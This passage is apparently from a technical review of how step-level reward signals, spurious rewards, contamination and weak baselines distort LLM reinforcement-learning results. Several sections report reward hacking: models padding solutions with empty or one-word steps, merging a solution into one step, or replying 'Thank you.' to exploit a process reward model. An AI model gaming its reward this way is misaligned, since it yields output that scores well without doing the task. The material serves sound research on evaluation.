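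PRM scores can also enter GRPO without this amplification. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) normalises the outcome reward as usual, then adds a weighted PRM score without dividing it by a standard deviation. For each wrong answer, the paper's method, PROGRS, first subtracts the average PRM score of the wrong answers in the group. In one example, a fluent but wrong solution scores 0.736 and the wrong answers average 0.643, so only 0.093 remains. The weight does not cancel here, even when every answer in the group is wrong. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 74.9% with 8 rollouts per problem, compared with 69.7% for an outcome-only method with 16.

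The subtraction also makes this gain harder to interpret, because it lowers the scores of wrong answers while correct answers keep theirs. If correct answers average 0.80, the PRM term separates them from wrong ones by 0.157 before the subtraction and by 0.80 after it. Some of the gain could therefore come from a stronger reward for being right, which an outcome-only method could also provide. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged. That would be true if PROGRS subtracted the same constant from every rollout, but it subtracts only from the wrong ones.

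### The same signal as a reward and as a loss

A signal can also enter training without changing the reward, through an auxiliary loss, which is a second objective that the algorithm optimises alongside the main one. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* uses ordinary supervised learning for this loss, training the model to write the prediction that would have been correct, given what it saw next. These targets never become advantages, so GRPO's normalisation can't amplify them.

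The table shows how the final 4-billion-parameter models did on the 140 games. All of them used the same seed and training budget.

| How the signal enters training | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| No signal, standard GRPO | 42.9 |
| Reward, standard GRPO | 0.7 |
| Reward, ignoring groups in which every rollout fails | 40.7 |
| Reward, normalised separately and capped | 27.9 |
| Reward, no division by standard deviation | 52.9 |
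| Auxiliary loss, correct targets | 68.6 |
| Auxiliary loss, shuffled targets | 81.4 |

Sampling error from the games alone is up to about 8 points either way, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. But the best and worst uses of the correct scores differ by 68 points, even though the model, the tasks and the information in the signal are the same.

The last row is a placebo control. Yu Wang shuffled the correct predictions across steps, so the model was trained to write the right kind of text, but that text contained no information about its current situation. If the auxiliary loss worked by teaching the agent how its environment behaves, shuffling should have removed the gain.

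The first version of *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, from July 2026, reported a gain of about 20 points from the auxiliary loss. It already included the shuffled arm, which did as well as the arm with correct targets, and stated that each endpoint came from a single seed. The revised version adds two seeds for the main arms. The numbers below are average success rates over the last six checks during training, so they differ somewhat from the 140-game results.

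| Training | Seed 0 | Seed 42 | Seed 96 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 49.5 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 46.7 |
| + correct targets | 69.3 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 60.9 |
| + shuffled targets | 76.0 | 60.4 | 48.9 | 61.8 |
| + random words in the same format | 73.4 | 77.6 | 60.9 | 70.6 |

The average gain from correct targets falls to 14.2 points, with individual gains of +19.8, +24.4 and −1.6 for the three seeds. With a standard error of 8.0 and only three pairs, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −20 to +49. It is therefore less certain than it appeared in the first version that the auxiliary loss helps even on average. Yu Wang did these extra runs with the same code and model family, so they test the effect of the seed but not of the laboratory.

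The placebo result held up better. Shuffled targets did as well as correct ones on average, and random words did better with every seed. Yu Wang also tested simpler explanations. Training twice on each batch without extra targets gave 48.9%, so additional computation was not enough to explain the gain. Random changes of similar size to the updates gave 43.2%, so disturbing the model was not enough either. Training on new, well-formed text seems to help, perhaps by acting as a regulariser (a constraint that keeps a model from fitting its training data too narrowly). The first two rows of the table alone would suggest that the gain comes from the content of the predictions, but shuffled predictions also produce it.

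The auxiliary loss was no longer safe on a larger model. With 8 billion parameters, training on correct targets collapsed completely with two seeds and reached 72.4% with the third. When the weight on the auxiliary loss was halved, one of the collapsed runs reached 65.1% instead. Unlike λ in the reward, this weight doesn't pass through GRPO's normalisation, so reducing it has an effect. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the auxiliary loss raised success by 11.0 points with one seed and lowered it by 9.9 with another.

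### Adding up the scores of many steps

Valuing a step by the sum of the PRM scores that follow it is a problem when most scores are positive, because longer solutions then receive more reward.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented an early failure of this kind in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematics problems and added raw PRM scores to a reward for correct answers. The model learned to write long lists of empty steps. In one example, "Understand pattern." scored 0.98, "Solve." scored 0.93, and later steps were a single word or an emoji. That solution scored 146 in total, while a correct answer was worth 5. Accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was 24.9% before training, 30.6% after training on correctness alone, and 11.2% after one pass through the data with the raw PRM scores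 added.

Gao and colleagues tried two ways of bounding the total. Clipping replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a chosen threshold, so only steps that score below η affect the total. Differencing, which they call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. These differences telescope, so the total from any step onward is that step's own score, except for the last step, whose score Delta drops. The total for the whole solution is therefore the score of its first step.

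Another option is to keep only the worst step's score, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Stop Summation* with a method called PURE. They noticed that developers often judge a solution by its lowest step score when they use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, but add the scores up when they train on the same PRM. In PURE, the value of a step is the lowest score from that step onward, and steps after the worst one get a value of zero.

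Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a correct solution scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. A second solution is the same but has five filler steps at the end, each scored 0.9. A third has the filler and also a mistake in its second step, which scores 0.3. The rules value the three solutions as follows:

| Rule | Correct solution | Correct, with filler | Mistake, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
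| Clipping, then sum (η = 0.85) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
| Delta, then sum | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The plain sum ranks the padded mistake far above the short correct solution. The other three rules give the filler no reward. Delta gives all three solutions the same total, but the mistake still shows in the value from the second step onward, which is 0.3 in the third solution and 0.8 in the others.

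In practice, PURE uses a smooth version of the minimum. It multiplies each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then adds up the results:

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score. At T = 0.1, the value Cheng and colleagues used, the filler in the example still raises the total slightly, from 0.84 to 0.87, while it raises the plain sum by 4.5.

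Summation can also teach a model to stop working halfway. Cheng and colleagues show a nine-step solution in which the first three steps describe a plan and later steps contain errors. With the sum, the three planning steps get values of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, and the other steps get negative values. Training on these values makes planning more likely and solving less likely. With the minimum, every step gets a negative value, and the first mistake gets the most negative one.

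Changing only this rule decided whether training worked. When Cheng and colleagues used the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 on five mathematics benchmarks, below the 39.5 of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. When they used the minimum with the same PRM, the model's reported average was 49.3. The five scores they list average 48.3, so one of the printed numbers must be wrong. Training on correct answers alone gave 48.3.

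A team that used the sum would have judged this PRM harmful, but the evidence that it beats an outcome reward is weak. The best model in the study combined the PRM with known answers for a tenth of the problems and averaged 53.3, five points above the outcome-only model. Almost all of that lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which the combined model scored 82.5 and the outcome-only model scored 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, the combined model averaged 46.0 and the outcome-only model 45.3.

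Gao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. Clipping and Delta together raised accuracy from 11.2% to 31.4%, but the outcome-only model already scored 30.6%. When answers were sampled at random instead of taking the most likely token each time, the combination scored 28.2% and the outcome-only model 27.1%. Bounding the scores thus removed a 19-point loss relative to outcome-only training and left a gain of about one point. The combination also improved on outcome-only training across several larger models, on all but one reported measure.

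### What the outcome-only arm already learns

Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a PRM that estimates the value of steps from the group's own rollouts. They argue that it is therefore wrong to treat outcome-only GRPO as training without step-level information, as comparisons of this kind do.

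The reason is that rollouts for the same prompt often begin the same way. Suppose three of four invoice rollouts start by searching the folder and earn 1, 1 and 0, while the fourth starts with the mailbox and earns 0. The group mean is 0.5, so without division by the standard deviation the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The first three rollouts share an identical first action, so their updates to that action add up:

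0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 = 3 × (2/3 − 1/2)

Here 2/3 is the average reward of the rollouts that searched the folder, and 1/2 is the average of the whole group. The difference is a Monte Carlo estimate of the action's advantage from a small number of rollouts. The update is the same as if a PRM had scored the folder search at 2/3 in all three rollouts. The same applies at every later point where some rollouts are still identical and others have branched off.

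The amount of step-level credit a group provides depends on how much its rollouts overlap. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* reports that overlapping beginnings are very common in real training. But the tokens must match exactly. Two rollouts that make the same decision in different words share nothing after the wording diverges, and once a rollout has diverged from all the others, its own final reward is the only estimate for everything that follows.

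Group size changes the strength of the outcome-only arm, so a dense signal could look valuable with 4 rollouts per prompt and redundant with 64. A PRM that estimates the average success rate of the folder search would add little in a group that has already sampled that search many times. It would add something new if it could score a step no other rollout has taken. PRIME kept its lead with larger groups, so it seems to have supplied something that extra rollouts did not.

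The hidden PRM also has a defect in that it counts a step once for every rollout that contains it. In the example, the folder search counts three times and the mailbox search once. Sullivan and Koller find that such imbalances can interfere with both trying new actions and exploiting good ones. They propose a small correction, λ-GRPO, which did better than standard GRPO on reasoning benchmarks and reached its best performance sooner, with almost no extra compute. A dense signal that outperforms standard GRPO might therefore have a smaller lead over λ-GRPO, which uses no extra signal.

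### Code, settings and stopping points

Some training choices that affect results never appear in a paper's description of its algorithm, as researchers first found in games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and different random seeds. The average learning curves for two groups of five runs looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that code details such as reward scaling accounted for most of PPO's advantage over TRPO, an older method.

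A default in the training software had a large effect in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. GRPO's formula compares the four rollouts in a group, but the software computed the mean and standard deviation over every step of every rollout, up to 200 values. No value in a pool of n can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the mean, which is 1.5 for a pool of 4 and about 14 for a pool of 200. Yu Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9, which would be impossible under the usual formula. Pooling the steps also removes the protection that telescoping seemed to offer, because rewards that cancel over a whole rollout still differ from one step to the next.

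A single line of code can change what a model learns even when the signal and the aggregation rule stay the same. In one version of PURE, Cheng and colleagues used the average step reward of the other rollouts as a baseline and subtracted it from every step's reward, so longer solutions had it subtracted more times. Suppose two solutions each have a total reward of 0.8 and the baseline is 0.2. A two-step solution ends up with 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and a six-step solution ends up with 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The model learned to write its whole solution as one step, which leaves a PRM no steps to compare. Cheng and colleagues replaced this baseline with one that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

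They also trained PURE with RLOO, GRPO, REINFORCE++ and PPO's usual advantage estimator. All four performed similarly for the first 150 steps, but REINFORCE++ became briefly unstable around step 220. Their version of GRPO divides the process rewards by a standard deviation, as in the runs that collapsed on ALFWorld, but this caused no visible problems here. REINFORCE++ was the least stable of the four, yet in the other study it did not collapse when trained on the prediction reward that made agents collapse under GRPO. Neither study supports a general ranking of algorithms by how safely they handle dense signals.

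Ordinary settings also vary a lot between papers. *Part I* (2025), the first instalment of a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning, publishes a configuration with 24 settings. The penalty for moving away from the starting model is zero there, 0.001 in PURE, 0.01 in Yu Wang's runs and 0.1 in those of Gao and colleagues. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the penalty can enter training in different ways. But a strong penalty limits how far a model can exploit a flawed signal, so the same PRM might seem safe in one of these pipelines and dangerous in another.

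Training settings can differ even between the arms of one study. Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the model trained on PRM scores alone and 10⁻⁶ for the outcome-only model. There may be good practical reasons for the lower rate, since an unreliable reward often calls for smaller updates, but the difference between the two arms then reflects both the signal and the learning rate.

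Group size affects how soon training collapses, but not in a consistent direction. Yu Wang repeated the collapsing run with 4, 8 and 16 rollouts per group, keeping the total number of rollouts constant. Success reached zero after 85, 135 and 80 steps respectively. Someone who tried only the first two sizes would have concluded that larger groups delay the collapse.

The conclusion about a signal can reverse depending on when researchers stop training and test the model. Gao and colleagues normalised the raw PRM scores before adding them to the reward. The model scored 29.7% after two passes through the data, within a point of outcome-only training, but 12.4% after five. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run. The model they trained on PRM scores alone began to exploit the PRM at step 270 of a planned 500, eventually giving replies such as "Thank you." that contained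 no mathematics. Its reported average of 49.3 is what a developer can get by monitoring accuracy on problems with known answers and stopping in time. A developer without known answers would see the reward keep rising, and lacking those answers is one of the main reasons to use a PRM.

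## When do training gains mislead, and which controls expose the error?

A benchmark score can rise during training for reasons unrelated to the signal. In Yu Wang's household-task runs, shuffled predictions helped as much as correct ones. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to the reward when models are trained on outcome rewards, and this happens on models and mathematics benchmarks that many studies of dense signals also use.

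### Gains from rewards that contain no information

*Spurious Rewards* (Rulin Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the reward for correct answers with progressively worse substitutes, keeping the algorithm and other settings the same. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
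|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | the correct answer | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | a most common answer that is wrong | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Format | any answer in a box, as the prompt requests | +22.0 | +13.8 |
| Random | a coin flip | +15.6 | +21.4 |

By step 300, rewards assigned by coin flip had produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards. Suppose a new step-level signal raised the same model's score by 24 points. At most about 3 of those points could come from the information in the signal, because coin-flip rewards raised the score by about 21. A comparison with only the untrained model would make the signal look like a great success.

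Among other model families, the two OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat under spurious rewards and improved significantly only with correct ones, while the Llama models mostly gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published methods on ten models. One trains on the test problems using majority votes as labels, and the other trains on a single example. Both matched ground-truth training on Qwen models but often did not improve the others.

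Gains from incorrect rewards are easier to explain. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reasoning behind them may be mostly sound. An answer must also be readable to match any label, so training on these rewards partly teaches the model format.

Random rewards are harder. One might think they work because most of the rewarded answers happen to be correct, but then most of the penalised answers are correct too, and the two effects cancel. Shao and colleagues instead point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move a token's probability. For each token, GRPO maximises

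min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where A is the advantage and ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token gets no more upward pushes once its probability has risen by 20%, and no more downward pushes once it has fallen by 20%. Random advantages average zero, so within these limits the pushes cancel. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones.

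With ε = 0.2, the limits for a token with probability 0.5 are 0.4 and 0.6, and the two corrections balance. For a token with probability 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, only the upward correction occurs. The same is true for every token with probability above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. Random rewards therefore raise the probability of tokens that were already very likely.

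Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found this bias even in a choice between two actions with the same expected reward. REINFORCE behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted toward whichever action the starting policy favoured.

Whether that drift helps depends on how the model already tends to answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it can't run the code and has to generate the output itself. It is right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the overall score to about 59.5%, accounting for roughly half of the observed gain.

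A prompt can produce a similar shift. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", it scored 64.4% without training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%, because those models do worse with code.

The evidence that clipping is the cause is weaker than the evidence for the habit. Without clipping, random rewards gave no robust improvement over about 650 steps, but these runs were unstable, and some seeds improved by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the clipping bias and concludes that this bias gives the model no meaningful learning signal. The paper finds that clipping lowers entropy, but that lower entropy alone doesn't improve accuracy.

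### Had the models seen the test?

A different explanation is that Qwen had already memorised many of the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and gave the correct answer for 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, Qwen's rates fell to 0% and 2.0%, so skill at guessing the missing text can't explain its performance on MATH-500.

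Wu, Zhang and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems, with random numbers and up to 20 operations. The answers are often long decimals that a model will almost never match exactly, so a reward of 1 or 0 would rarely be 1. They gave partial credit instead:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

In this formula, a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.4 earns 1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.78. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined performance.

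This result is consistent with contamination but doesn't isolate it as the cause, because the task also changed from competition mathematics to arithmetic and the correct reward now gave partial credit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also point out that a typical token on the ten-step problems has a probability of around 0.5, where clipping has no preferred direction. Random rewards might therefore fail on these problems even if memorisation played no part in their success on MATH-500.

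A cleaner test keeps the training run the same and changes only the benchmark. The original experiments with Qwen2.5-Math-7B come close to this by testing on two years of AIME. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards clearly led, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, which is less than two problems out of 30. In the memorisation audit, Qwen was given 60% of each problem and completed 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from 2025. Contamination probably accounts for a good part of the gain on AIME 2024, though scores on 30 problems are too noisy to show how much.

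Later papers disagree about why random rewards produce gains. Chen and colleagues report such gains in Llama and QwQ models as well, and conclude that contamination can't be the whole explanation. This is a serious objection, although most of their tests also use MATH-500. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it claims switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of what it sets out to explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2026) links such surprising results to how well the model and the task were matched before training.

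In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues adopt the clipping explanation and add that such gains need not reflect improved capability. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as diagnostic controls.

Judging a signal doesn't require settling this dispute. Clipping, memorised answers and practice with the format would all raise a placebo arm's score too, so subtracting the placebo's gain removes most of their effect. Testing on recent problems and several model families then shows whether the remaining gain generalises.

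There is more than one way to build the placebo for a dense signal. Suppose two rollouts have step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, 0.3, 0.2. Shuffling the scores within each rollout hides which step was bad but preserves the totals of 1.9 and 0.9, so the model can still learn which rollout was better. Shuffling all six scores together removes that information too. If the correct scores do no better than scores shuffled within rollouts, the signal may work as a finer outcome reward, but its step-level detail adds nothing. Step-level detail can't add anything in DataPRM, because it averages the step scores of each rollout, and the average is the same in any order.

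### Weak baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models. Most of the papers understated the model's performance before training. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated.

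The likely causes are mundane, such as an unsuitable prompt format, code that fails to recognise correct answers, a poor sampling temperature, a low limit on output length, or a prompt without worked examples. A model can learn to cope with many of these during training, which raises its score even if it hasn't become better at mathematics.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the standardised score was 64.3%, compared with 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. The model is unusually sensitive to its prompt. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, irrelevant placeholder text raised its score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, only 2 points less than the gain from 300 steps of training on random rewards. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowered the base model's accuracy, and that much of the model's apparent improvement during training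 was adaptation to this template.

If the standardised baseline is right and the trained model's score stays at 70.8%, the gain from random rewards shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5. But the trained model's score might also rise under a better evaluation. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without rerunning the models, so their analysis shows that the size of the gains is unknown, not that the gains are false. Measuring it requires running the untrained model, the outcome-only model and the model trained on the signal through the same evaluation, with the same prompt, answer checker and length limit. A prompt that suits each model, chosen on separate validation problems, makes the comparison fairer still.

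Comparing two trained models removes some of this error, since both have had the chance to learn the format. But the comparison is still biased if the researchers tuned one arm more than the other. Suppose a team tries ten settings for its new signal and one for the outcome-only baseline, and the settings make no real difference. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will be about 3.1 points above average by luck alone. Giving both arms the same number of trials prevents this bias. Retraining the chosen settings with new seeds gives scores that aren't inflated by picking the best run.

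### How much of a gain is noise?

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score on n problems is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score is 9.1 percentage points on the 30 problems of an AIME exam and 2.2 points on MATH-500. When two such models each take the test once, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times larger, or 12.9 and 3.2 points. A 5-point lead on AIME is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

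Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this kind of variation by testing nine fixed models 20 times each with different random seeds. Scores varied widely between runs, with reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The upper end looks too high, because the standard deviation on a 30-problem test can't exceed 9.1 points if answers to different problems are independent. The largest figures may be ranges between the best and worst runs.

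Changing the sampling temperature also moved average scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p, which excludes the least likely tokens from sampling, moved them by up to 8. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under standard conditions, they found that reinforcement learning had produced little or no significant improvement in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but larger gains in Qwen2.5-Math base models.

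One recommendation for small benchmarks is to average at least ten test runs. This reduces the noise from sampling answers, but not the noise from the choice of problems or from the training run. A model that always solves 15 of the 30 problems and never solves the rest will score 50% every time, yet its score on 30 new problems could easily be 9 points higher or lower. Repeated tests of one checkpoint also can't show how much the results would change if the model were trained again.

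To account for variation between training runs, researchers have to train each arm several times. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and δ the true gain. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

runs. If both σ and δ are 2 points, n is 15.7, or 16 runs per arm. (An exact calculation for a t-test gives 17.) A 4-point gain needs about a quarter as many and a 1-point gain four times as many.

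With three runs per arm, the chance of detecting a true 2-point gain is below 25%. With so few runs, an observed gain must exceed 3.2 points to count as significant, so any study that detected the 2-point gain would overstate it by at least 60%.

Experiments that train agents may need far more runs to detect small gains. The success rates of Yu Wang's three standard GRPO runs had a standard deviation of 6.7 points. At that level of variation, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 175 runs per arm, while a 14-point gain would take about four. These run counts are rough because the standard deviation comes from only three runs.

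### Equal steps, equal samples or equal time

Dense signals usually require extra computation, which the outcome-only arm could have used for something else. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) is a useful case because it compares methods in more than one way. It starts from ordinary GRPO and pauses at a few points in a solution where the model is uncertain about what to write next. At each point, it samples eight continuations to estimate the value of the partial solution, then gives more credit to segments where the value rises than to segments where it falls. VinePPO samples continuations to estimate value at every step.

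| Model | Compared with | Held equal | ProbePO | Other method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 27 steps | 41.11 | 38.26 | +2.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 11.14 hours | 41.03 | 39.08 | +1.95 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | VinePPO | 1,000 steps | 19.34 | 17.31 | +2.03 |

The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks. With equal steps, both arms make the same number of updates, so the comparison measures how much the model learns per update and doesn't count the time spent on extra sampling. With equal time, the faster method can make more updates. The equal-time comparison is closer to what a developer with a fixed budget needs to know, though its result also depends on the hardware and code efficiency.

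The lead over GRPO is about a third smaller with equal time than with equal steps, as one would expect if part of it came from extra computation. However, the two comparisons used different GPUs and differed in other ways, and on MATH-500 alone the lead grew from 3.40 to 4.49 points. Hu and colleagues also don't report repeating the training with different seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.8, which is larger than the 1.95-point lead. The method did better than GRPO on all three models they tried, but that would happen one time in eight even if the method had no effect.

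A further check would be to give GRPO the same sampling budget as ProbePO. For each problem, ProbePO generates 8 full solutions and up to 40 continuations. If continuations average half the length of a full solution, 40 of them use as many tokens as 20 more solutions, so GRPO could use groups of 28 instead of 8. Larger groups also give GRPO better step-level credit, so this is probably the strongest outcome-only competitor, but neither comparison with GRPO includes it.

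The comparison with VinePPO is easier to interpret because ProbePO scored higher with fewer GPU-hours (231 versus 944). Giving both methods the same amount of time would only have helped ProbePO. The baseline is still in question, though, because VinePPO's own paper reports 46.0% on MATH-500, while it scored 43.69% here with a stricter answer checker and different GPUs. That 2.3-point difference is slightly larger than ProbePO's 2.1-point lead on the same benchmark, so using the published number would have put VinePPO ahead.

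Hu and colleagues also include an arm that places the same number of pauses at random. It averaged 40.06, compared with 41.36 for the full method. This comparison controls for the extra computation and tests whether the choice of points matters. Estimates made at random points still measure progress, so the arm isn't a placebo for the whole signal.

### A design that separates the signal from its delivery

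Most of these controls fit into one experiment. Suppose a team wants to test a PRM on the invoice agent. It trains four arms with the PRM's scores, which are either correct or shuffled among all the steps in a group of rollouts. In each case, the scores enter either the reward, before GRPO normalises it, or the advantage, after normalisation. A fifth arm uses the outcome reward alone. Every arm gets the same tuning effort, training time and evaluation. With invented success rates, the results might be:

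| Delivery | Correct scores | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | 90% | 89% |
| Added to the advantage | 90% | 85% |

Suppose the outcome-only arm reaches 84%, and adding PRM scores to either the reward or the advantage raises this by 6 points. Comparing only these arms would credit the PRM with the full gain in both cases. But when the scores enter the reward, shuffled scores produce 5 of the 6 points, so only 1 comes from the PRM's information. When they enter the advantage, shuffled scores produce only 1 point, and the other 5 come from the PRM's information.

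The compute required depends on which of these differences the team wants to detect. Estimating the average benefit of correct over shuffled scores uses all four arms, so it needs the fewest runs per arm. Estimating the benefit within one delivery uses only two arms and needs twice as many runs per arm. Testing whether the benefit differs between the deliveries requires subtracting one noisy difference from another, which doubles the runs per arm again. The table assumes effects of 2 points, a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, and the 11.14 hours on eight GPUs that each run took in ProbePO's equal-time comparison.

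| Effect to detect | Runs per arm | Total runs | GPU-hours | Days on one eight-GPU machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit of correct scores | 8 | 40 | 3,600 | 19 |
| Benefit within one delivery | 16 | 80 | 7,100 | 37 |
| Difference in benefit between deliveries | 32 | 160 | 14,300 | 74 |

Repeating the experiment on a second model family doubles these figures. Testing ten settings per arm beforehand adds 50 runs per family, or about 4,500 GPU-hours. Each additional signal needs four more arms. For the 21 signals in QVal, 16 runs per arm would take about 121,000 GPU-hours on one model.

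The outcome-only arm is necessary because a placebo can do harm. Random scores lowered the performance of Yu Wang's agent by 26 points, so a signal could beat its placebo by 20 points and still be worse than no signal.

Even a perfect version of this experiment covers only two deliveries, one optimiser, and the models and tasks tested. A third delivery could still reverse the order of two signals, as switching between the raw and rescaled pipelines did in the earlier invented example. If correct scores do no better than shuffled ones, the PRM may have ranked the agent's actions badly, or it may have ranked them well but added nothing the agent wasn't already learning from the outcome reward. The training results can't separate these explanations, so the team would have to check the scores directly.

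## How can reward functions be compared without training a policy?

Even when the true reward for a task is known, subtracting it from a candidate reward on each transition is a poor way to compare them, because very different numbers can lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s'. The difference can also be small when the rewards favour opposite behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a reward function multiplied by a tiny number is numerically close to its own negative, although the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

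Suppose that at each step an agent has either the draft or the final invoice open, and can keep that file open or switch to the other. The true reward is 1 for each step that ends with the final invoice open, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. One candidate reward function doubles the true reward and adds potential-based shaping, with a potential of 10 for the final invoice and 0 for the draft. The other candidate gives a reward of 1 for every switch.

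| Move | True reward | Doubled and shaped | Paid per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Draft to final | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Final to draft | 0 | −10 | 1 |
| Keep the final | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The Euclidean distance from the true reward (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 14.1 for the first candidate and 1.4 for the second. Yet the first leads the agent to open the final invoice and keep it open, which is the right behaviour, while the second leads it to switch files forever.

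A useful distance between reward functions should be zero when they differ only by shaping or positive rescaling. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this property policy invariance and treats it as crucial for direct comparison. A distance that can be zero between two different functions is called a pseudometric.

### Removing the shaping first

EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the pseudometric that Gleave and colleagues proposed, works in two steps. The first converts each reward function to a canonical form:

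C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

The capital letters S, A and S' stand for states and actions drawn independently at random, so the average of R(s, A, S') is the mean reward for leaving s, and the average of R(s', A, S') is the mean reward for leaving s'. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 10, it also lowers their mean by 10, so subtracting the mean cancels the change. The term for s' likewise cancels the potential of the next state, and the last term removes constant shifts.

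In the shaped candidate, the mean reward is 5.5 for leaving the draft, −4.5 for leaving the final invoice and 0.5 overall. The canonical reward for moving from the draft to the final invoice is

11 + 0.9 × (−4.5) − 5.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

| Canonical reward for | True reward | Doubled and shaped | Paid per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the draft | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Draft to final | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
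| Final to draft | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
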